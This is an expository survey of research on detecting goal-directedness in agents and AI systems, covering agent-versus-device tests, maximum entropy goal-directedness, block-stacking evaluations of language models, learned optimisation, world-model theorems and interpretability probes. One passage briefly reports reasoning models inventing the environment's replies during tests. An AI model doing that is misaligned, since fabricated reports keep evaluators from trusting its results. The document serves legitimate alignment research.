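Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses. If the system is a device, it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it takes the best action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis gives the observed behaviour a probability. If the observer starts out thinking them equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

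Each probability is an average over many possible devices or agents. This prevents an observer from inventing a rule or a goal to match the behaviour after watching it.

They tried this on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the square ahead. That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, which gives about 280 trillion possible rule tables. An agent could have one of only four goals, one for each balloon.

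| What the object did | Which explanation the test favoured |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so an object that only reacted to its surroundings was unlikely to end up there.

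Whether an object is classed as an agent or a device depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. One object that headed for a balloon and then turned towards another looked like a device until the researchers included agents that can switch goals. If any computer program counts as a device, some devices contain planners, and the agent hypothesis can then lead the device hypothesis by no more than a fixed margin, however long the observer watches.

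### Systems that would have acted differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They object that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock that happens to plug a pipe for an agent that wants to stop the water. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it does not meet their definition.

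In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. There is a 90 per cent chance that cheese is on the right and a 10 per cent chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

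against 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The two numbers swap, so a mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the ice should choose left. If it keeps choosing right however often it repeats the task, it may just have a habit of going right.

The same method can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because that led to cheese.

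A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the finished policy would not adapt to a changed environment, but training in that environment would have produced a different policy.

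The cricket test suits this definition because the experimenter changes what the wasp's action leads to. Normally, a cricket she leaves on the threshold is still there when she comes back up, but in the test the experimenter moves it. Twelve of Brockmann's wasps kept inspecting the burrow through all 15 displacements, so they showed no sign of being agents in this part of their work. If the wasps in Fabre's second colony that soon dragged the cricket straight in were responding to its repeated displacement, they did adapt.

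Even the wasps that keep repeating the inspection might count as agents if they are considered together with natural selection. If something moved the crickets in every generation, wasps that skipped the inspection would probably leave more young, and the routine would change. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. On this account, the wasp's routine does have a real purpose, which comes mostly from evolution.

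Baerends's wasps may only have been following a fixed rule when they brought more food to a poorly stocked nest. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires the rule itself to change when the effects of the actions change.

Language models are harder to place because their weights usually stay fixed during use, but a prompt can tell them that an action now has a different effect. In the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues say that language models probably belong on the Gregorian floor of Dennett's tower, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how well, and to how many kinds of change. For example, a person adapts to cold quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

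### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, and someone has to decide beforehand which parts of the situation count as rules that could change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that the procedure finds an agent in one diagram of a mouse seeking cheese but not in another, although both describe essentially the same situation. The paper proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures the degree of goal-directedness and takes three steps to calculate.

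1. Choose a goal and write it as a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and maximising it avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it pursues the cheese.
3. Use whichever of these behaviours best predicts the mouse's real choices, and calculate how much better it does than random guessing.

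As a formula,

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log₂ π\*(*d* | *s*) − log₂ (1/*n*) ) ],

where π is the system's actual policy, π\* is one of the maximum entropy policies from step 2, *d* is the action taken, *s* is what the system observed and *n* is the number of available actions. The average E is over what the system really does, the sum is over its decisions, and the maximum is over the choice of π\*. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits.

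Suppose the mouse makes one decision, toward the cheese or away from it, and goes toward it with probability *q*. The best prediction also gives that choice probability *q*, so

MEG = *q* log₂(*q*/0.5) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/0.5).

- If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, the score is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.
- If it goes toward the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the score is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or about 0.53 bits.
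- If it goes toward the cheese half the time, the score is 0.

Going the wrong way one time in ten lowers the mouse's score by nearly half. But evidence accumulates over repeated choices. Twenty choices at 90 per cent accuracy provide about 10.6 bits of evidence on average, or odds of roughly 1,600 to 1 against random choice.

Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Less intuitively, a mouse that goes toward the cheese only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.53, because its avoidance is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

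They also prove that if a system's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week for evidence of a long-term goal. But the score can't distinguish pursuing tomorrow's state for its own sake from pursuing it as a step toward something later.

The measure also has to exclude utility functions that depend on the actions themselves, like the one that made Grace's twitching creature a perfect maximiser. If such functions are allowed, every policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as the agent's location. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would give little insight.

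In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy 4 × 10 grid to a target without going over a cliff. The agent always followed the best policy while the researchers varied the size of the target. Its score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, in natural-log units, because a larger target is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. When the researchers let an algorithm search for a utility function that fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent kept heading for the nearest target squares, so its behaviour seemed to fit the goal of reaching those squares in particular, although the goal set by the researchers included the others.

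### Language models that do less than they can

A poor chess player may be trying as hard as a grandmaster. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

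Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model measures blocks well enough to build one of 18 cm, but it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A score of 1 would mean the model made full use of its abilities, even if a better model would have built a taller tower.

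To estimate the abilities, the researchers tested each one separately. For example, they asked a model to work out the height of a single block from noisy measurements and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 times which blocks it would choose for a tower if it always measured that well. There were four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them
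- given the heights, divide the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible
- work out that division and also build the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that an action goes wrong and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia
- do the same without knowing the heights in advance

In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring.

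Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, then went ahead without doing so and built towers that were not the best possible.

One explanation is that models get worse as the text they work with gets longer. The team checked this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation.

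On the tower-measuring task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it still performed far below what its measured abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when the researchers counted measurements or tested whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. All these tests involved stacking blocks, though, and the researchers say a firm conclusion would need hundreds of tasks in many settings.

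A low score is also hard to interpret because it covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that aim instead. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026. The team tried reasoning models, but these models often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

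A follow-up paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes and examines its internal activity. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still collected the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. An observer who saw only the runs with a door could not have known that the model sometimes collects the key even when it has no use for it.

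### What behaviour leaves open

A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no general method can distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. A tennis player who wants to win may behave exactly like one who wants to win by a certain margin. MacDermott and colleagues ran into this problem when their agent seemed to want only the nearest target squares.

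Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by changing the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with bread or by feeding the mouse first, as in outcome devaluation. Each test rules out some descriptions of the goal but leaves more specific ones open. That may be enough for most practical purposes, since someone keeping a mouse out of a pantry doesn't need to know which cheese it prefers. The remaining uncertainty matters if the descriptions imply different behaviour in a situation nobody has tested.

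*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a rat that first wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, then on another occasion wants the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. Combining its two routes is different from combining the two goals and then finding the best route to all three cheeses. An observer therefore can't reliably predict what the rat will do when it wants all three from a record of its movements, unless the observer has also worked out which cheeses it wanted each time.

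Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for it may look the same as one wandering about. MEG gives a score of 0 here, even if the mouse wants cheese. With two mice, one that moves away from the cheese might have a poor sense of smell or might be bluffing. The calculations in this case also grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness are not objective, because they measure how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

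The measures could still be useful even if that conclusion is right. Dennett's account was always about successful prediction, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may have practical value if researchers state their assumptions. It would be a more serious problem if the predictions failed in new situations, where people most need them.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that this can happen even under favourable conditions. They assume that the observer knows the AI system's goal, and that the system always chooses what it believes is best and correctly predicts the results of its actions in the environment where people have watched it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to get a good outcome for as many patients as possible.

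In a hypothetical example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B for patients of five equally common types, two of which have healthy blood pressure. A works for both of those types and B works for one. Among the other three types, each treatment works for one. The AI then has to treat people who are also taking a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment while on the drug, so the AI's choice depends on its world model. Two models fit all the observations equally well. In one, A would now work for four of the five types and B for one. In the other, A would work for two and B for four. The two models lead to opposite choices, and an observer cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which one it has.

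Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule out a choice. The observer can rule out B only if A would beat it even on the assumptions least favourable to A. In A's worst case, it works only for the two types in which people have seen it work with healthy blood pressure, a share of 0.4. In B's best case, it works for everyone except the one type in which people have seen it fail with healthy blood pressure, a share of 0.8. Since 0.4 is less than 0.8, the observer can't rule out B. But if 90 per cent of patients had started with healthy blood pressure and responded at the same rates, A's worst case would be 0.9 and B's best case 0.55, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose B. An observer can therefore infer more from behaviour when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

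### What looking inside could settle

Inspecting a system's internals could help most with the problem Bellot and colleagues describe. If researchers could read the medical AI's world model, they could see what it expects treatment A to do for the untested patients. Internal evidence might also show that a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze without any, or that it moved away from the cheese as a bluff. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which features of the world its goals concern, in a way that would still hold in new environments. In 2024, they considered this approach too immature to replace behavioural tests.

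It could also narrow an overly broad description of a goal, for example by showing that the mouse responds to anything yellow. But Rajcic and Søgaard warn that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. A mouse that looks for yellow things may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. They also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task. A mouse might therefore reach a goal without explicitly representing it, which would leave researchers no such representation to find.

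Different networks may also implement the same goal in different ways. To test whether this makes goals unreadable, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because the small networks sorted data points and did not act in an environment. The classifier also saw only the networks' weights, not their activity as they ran. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier might explain the failure, though two kinds gave the same result.

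Nor can inspection settle whether a thermostat is an agent, because the people who disagree about that already agree on how a thermostat works.

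## Whether stored responses can cover a large world

Theory can rule out some accounts of how a system works without anyone inspecting it. If storing enough responses for a large world would take an impossible amount of space, a system that copes with such a world must compute some of its responses.

In the 1980s, researchers argued about whether stored responses could cover a large world. A classical planner makes a plan for one expected course of events, and the plan fails when something else happens. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) instead proposed a "universal plan" that stores a response for every situation the robot could meet. In the paper's example, someone stacks blocks while a baby keeps knocking them down. After each interruption, a robot with a universal plan looks up the response for the new situation and carries on.

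Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that the table of stored responses would be too big. A robot that observes *n* yes-or-no facts can face 2ⁿ situations. Twenty facts give 1,048,576 situations, and sixty give about 10¹⁸. Filling in the larger table at a million entries a second would take more than 36,000 years. Each new goal also needs its own table, because the right response to an open door depends on whether the robot is cleaning the kitchen or guarding it.

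A table is a wasteful way to store responses, so Ginsberg also considered circuits of logic gates. With 20 facts and a single decision, whether to act or not, there are 2^1,048,576 possible universal plans. If *a* is the number of possible actions, there are at most

16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*)

ways to wire up *g* gates. With *n* = 20 and *a* = 1, this number doesn't catch up with the number of plans until *g* reaches about 31,000, so most plans need at least that many gates. With 60 facts, most need about 10¹⁶.

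But most universal plans are gibberish that assigns unrelated actions to nearly identical situations. The claim that optimisers have measure zero had the same weakness, because we learn little about the few possibilities that matter by counting all of them. Ginsberg himself noticed a related difficulty, which is that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so his count might seem to prove that planning is impossible too. His only answer was that people evidently manage to figure out what to do, and a machine might copy their methods.

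### Rules that ignore most of the facts

Proponents of reactive agents replied that real problems have structure. The rule "if there is dust in the kitchen and the door is open, go through the door" depends on only two of the sixty facts, so it covers a quarter of the 10¹⁸ situations. Rules can also share parts. For example, several can use the same circuit to detect whether a block has something on top of it.

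As a test case, Ginsberg had proposed stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks allow more than 362,880 situations. Chapman's program Blockhead solves it efficiently. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson relied on a special sensor for how much of the word was finished. One could make a similar complaint about Blockhead's markers, since finding a loose block with the right letter is part of the task.

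Other tasks have less convenient structure. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely. Ginsberg also pointed out that a person whose blocks keep being moved by a baby might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and that the choice might depend on whose baby it is. He accepted that a robot could store responses for all the reasonably likely situations. In other situations, it would have to plan or be held back by the limits its designer had left.

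Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved that any universal plan that is both small and fast will sometimes fail to reach an achievable goal, unless a widely believed conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP is false. "Small" and "fast" mean that the storage and the time per action grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof uses puzzles in which the robot has to set switches to satisfy a long list of conditions. A small, fast universal plan would solve all of these puzzles quickly, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

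Dropping either of the two requirements makes the job easy in principle. A gigantic table can give its answer quickly. A small planner can work out the shortest plan from scratch, take the first step and then plan again, though it may need an enormous amount of time. The theorem therefore limits planners as much as tables, since any system that copes with every situation needs either a lot of storage or a lot of computing time.

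The small planner also has to find the *shortest* plan, or it may behave like the wasp. Suppose a robot has to switch on a lamp that stands next to a fan. Its planner produces "fan off, then lamp on" when the fan is on, and "fan on, then lamp on" when the fan is off. Either plan would work, but the robot takes only the first step before planning again, so it switches the fan on and off forever. A system that repeats itself in this way may therefore still have a planner.

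### A conversation made of stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. It describes an imaginary machine that holds typed conversations. The machine's programmers have listed, in a table, every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. After each remark, the machine finds a conversation that began the same way and types the next line. It would reply sensibly whatever anyone typed. Block still denies that it is intelligent, because its programmers did the thinking, as other people did for the rule-following robot.

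Block accepts that intelligence can come from mechanisms unlike ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose psychology works quite differently, and he considers them obviously intelligent. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the problem with Block's machine is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

Whichever of them is right about intelligence, the example shows that no finite set of behavioural tests can strictly rule out a table, because someone could always have stored the right responses. But a table covering every long conversation would be too large to build. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, a 30-turn conversation could go 10⁹⁰ ways, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that could handle all those conversations would have to compute its answers or store them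 in a highly compressed form.

### When training favours search

Training could compress responses into a set of general rules or into a procedure that searches for a good action. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce search. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is itself a search through possible networks, and the resulting network may be an optimiser or just a well-tuned set of heuristics.

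Their argument measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose that training supplies *P* bits altogether, and that the system will face *N* kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Building a search procedure uses up *f*(*x*) bits, but the procedure then contributes *x* bits in whatever situation comes up. The remaining bits go into heuristics, and the *N* situations have to share them. Each situation therefore gets

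(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

For example, let *P* be 10,000, and let a search procedure that contributes 8 bits cost 2,000 to build.

| Kinds of situation | Bits for each, heuristics only | Bits for each, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 808 |
| 250 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 |

Building the search procedure is worth the effort only if the world has more than 250 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues contrast plants, which follow fixed policies, with animals, which can work out what to do on the spot. A plant's policies have to be simple because evolution must spread its work over so many circumstances.

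They call this a toy model and admit that it makes questionable assumptions. The most important is that no two situations share a policy, which matters because the reactive side relies on such sharing. Blockhead meets a vast number of arrangements, but one policy works for all of them, so *N* would be 1 in this model.

Training may also lead to search because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be much shorter than the behaviour it produces. The route through a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions takes up to 10,000 bits to write down, while a program that solves any maze might take 3,000. A strong enough preference for short solutions could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if training used only one maze. But a short solution doesn't have to use search. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and Blockhead's circuit is short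 but contains no search.

Hubinger and colleagues list several conditions that would make learned search more or less likely:

- Training changes a network in small steps, so it will probably find a search procedure only if half-built versions already improve the results.
- The network must be able to represent such a procedure. A table that learns each response separately will never become an optimiser, however long the training lasts.
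- A penalty on running time favours heuristics, because they do the work in advance.
- Memory for intermediate results favours search.
- Tasks that involve predicting people may favour search, because a system that can model how people choose could reuse the same machinery to make choices of its own.

In 2019 they expected that many networks would be collections of heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Reasoning models have shifted that balance by doing more computation for each answer, and their chain of thought works as a memory. Both changes favour search, but finding out whether networks actually learn to search requires examining their internals.

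### What an agent must know to adapt

All of this concerns what training is likely to produce, but a theorem could show that some kinds of competence are impossible without a model of the world. The good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that at least one optimal controller always responds to the same state in the same way. Such a controller might do the same thing in every state, so the theorem doesn't prove that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls, though people often cite it for this.

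Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result closer to the popular version. They consider an agent that makes one decision, and change its environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise in the new conditions. If it still chooses well after a sufficiently wide range of changes, an observer can work out from its choices what causes what in the environment.

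Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a disease without a test for it. Treating a sick patient is worth 4 points more than not treating them, and treating a healthy one is worth 1 point less. If the chance of disease is *p*, treatment gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, on average. A researcher who knows these values can infer from the doctor's choices how well a vaccine works.

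1. The researcher says that the whole ward has had the vaccine, and the doctor treats nobody.
2. The researcher says that each patient comes from the vaccinated ward with probability *q*, and otherwise from a ward where everyone is sick. The doctor treats patients when *q* is low and stops when *q* reaches 0.89. At that point the two choices must be equally good, so *q*(5*p* − 1) + 4(1 − *q*) = 0, which gives *p* = 0.1.
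3. The researcher then asks about an unvaccinated ward, where the doctor treats everyone. This time the other ward contains only healthy patients, and the doctor starts treating when *q* reaches 0.5. Now *q*(5*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = 0, so *p* = 0.4.

The doctor's choices show that the vaccine cuts the risk from 40 per cent to 10. A doctor who didn't know this would have switched at the wrong points and treated the wrong patients.

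Richens and Everitt prove that the method works for almost all tasks of this kind, because the best choices under every such change determine the complete network of causes behind the result, along with its probabilities. If the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best, the recovered model has errors in proportion to the shortfall and may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has what it needs to adapt.

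The proof's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant part of its environment, and its decision must not affect the result by changing the environment. That excludes most robotics and reinforcement learning, though Richens and Everitt expect that others could extend the proof to these areas.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that act over many steps. They were responding to Brooks, who had argued that the world is its own best model and that an intelligent agent needs no other.

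The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the odds of each action's outcomes never change. Its goal may be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the hall, then returning to the dock, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. With *δ* = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent would. This limit on how far the agent may fall short is called a regret bound. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained, except that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

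Suppose the kitchen door sticks and opens on 70 per cent of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know this figure can infer it from the robot's choices.

1. The researcher sets a goal that the robot can achieve in two ways. It can flash a green light, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open *at most k* times. Or it can flash a red light, make the same ten pushes and have the door open *more than k* times.
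2. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the colour it flashes amounts to a bet on the result.
3. The researcher starts with *k* = 0 and raises it until the robot changes from red to green.

At *k* = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so a good robot flashes red. At *k* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it flashes green. The researcher takes (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65 as the estimate. With 100 pushes, the robot switches to green at *k* = 70, and the estimate is 0.695. By repeating this for every action and every possible result, the researcher gets a model that could simulate the whole environment.

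If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

A goal with ten pushes has 21 steps, because the robot must return to the door each time. For the sticking door, the bound gives these figures:

| Pushes | Steps in the goal (*n*) | Permitted shortfall (*δ*) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
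| 10 | 21 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one on goals of 2,001 steps must have accurate information about the door.

The bound is much less informative for rare events. If an event happens on one push in a thousand, an agent that meets the standard with *δ* = 0.1 on goals of 201 steps could still misestimate its probability by 0.003, three times the true value. It might treat the event as impossible. So an agent can have a good world model in this sense and still fail when an experimenter does something unusual, such as moving a cricket.

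Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With the longest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. However, the researchers had designed these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from choices alone. It does not show that agents designed without a model will acquire one.

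The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about its next step. Suppose a robot wants to be in the next room after one move, and the left door opens 70 per cent of the time and the right door 60 per cent. It should try the left door, and it should do the same if the figures are 7 and 6 per cent. The robot only has to know which action is more likely to work, not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent put no limit on what the underlying probabilities could be. A thermostat is similar, since it can switch on the boiler at the right moment without any information about how fast the room will warm up. Longer goals, by contrast, make an agent weigh one chance against another, such as the chance that a door will stick against the chance that a detour will drain the battery.

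### What the theorems leave open

The mapping robot consulted a map, but the theorem's world model may be much less than that. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators. Richens and colleagues require only that someone could work out the odds from the agent's policy.

A gigantic table with a good response for every goal would pass this test without predicting anything, so the theorem doesn't rule out stored responses. It shows that responses good enough for all these goals must contain as much information as a model of the environment. A physical system probably holds this information in a more compact form than a table, but that conclusion depends on the separate argument from size.

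*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a system for simulating the environments of language model agents and cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models. Its developers then trained a world model to simulate those environments. They had good reason to, because even if one could in principle extract the information from an agent's choices, one would still have to turn it into a working simulator.

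An agent can also have information without using it to plan. The amphetamine-exposed rats, for example, had learned that the pellets were bad but kept pressing the lever. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the model exists.

A world model also doesn't give an agent one stable goal. The agent in the theorem pursues whatever goal someone sets, and the proof depends on changing that goal repeatedly. Like the system Christiano described, the agent doesn't have to want what it works towards. The theorem doesn't require coherent preferences, so it doesn't support the claim that capable systems will become utility maximisers.

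The proof also uses goals that people would not normally give a robot, such as opening a door at most six times out of ten. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of such goals, and they expect that other sets would work. But the theorem would not apply to a system that was good at the tasks people actually give it and bad at these. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which is rarely true outside a game. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

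The theorem implies that training an agent to pursue a wide range of long goals is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. Where the environment is too complicated to learn, nobody can guarantee that an agent will do well on long tasks. This limit may not apply to a developer who needs only a narrow range of tasks, or responses chosen by looking one step ahead.

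## Whether trained networks store rules or make plans

An agent's choices can show that it has information about its world, but not whether it uses that information to look ahead. To find out, researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Some of these networks rely on many small rules, while others form plans and act on them. One chess network does both. It sometimes finds a winning move by looking ahead but plays a move that looks safer.

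### How to tell whether a plan is in use

Researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict some fact from the network's activations. If *h* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is a list of learned weights for answer *k*, a linear probe gives each answer the score *w*ₖ · *h* and predicts the answer with the highest score.

If a probe can predict from a robot's activations which way it will turn ten moves later, the network contains information about its own future, but that information may not be a plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting takes no planning. A probe can also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers train comparison probes on the raw input or on a network with random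 weights.

The next step is to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes too. One way is to add the probe's weights for a different answer to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *w*ₖ.

Another method is activation patching, which copies in activations from a run on a different input. If the robot was about to turn left but turns right after researchers add the weights for "right", the information was driving its behaviour. If it still turns left, the network may not have been using the information, even though researchers could read it. This test is much like adding an imaginary crate to the mapping robot's map.

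### Networks that rely on many small rules

*Emergent World Representations* (2023) describes a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The network had a world model of a sort, although nobody gave it the rules. The researchers could read the position of the discs from its activations and edit that position there to control the moves it predicted.

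Researchers who took such a network apart in 2024 suspected that it works out the position with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. If they are right, a world model and a collection of rules can be descriptions of the same thing at different levels of detail. They could not rule out that the network also uses a compact general method. A forum post, *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, offers mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out readable rules, though its author tested only a narrow set.

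*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics" too. It classifies neurons by the answers they promote, and the list for one neuron begins with 5, 005 and 05. Such rules could together produce a correct answer even though none of them performs addition. For 47 + 36, if one rule favours answers in the eighties and another favours answers ending in 3, the model will output 83.

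Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted paths accurately even in solar systems it had not seen before. Then they trained it a little further on a new task, giving the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Newton's law makes that force proportional to

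*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The formulas that best fitted the network's answers looked nothing like this, and they changed from one set of data to another.

The general version of the test gives a network many small artificial tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, such as the position on an Othello board. A network that has learned to base its answers on positions should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and should usually give different answers for different positions. The second condition rules out networks that always give the same answer. The Othello networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead. The theory roughly predicts this, since an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need a full model of its world.

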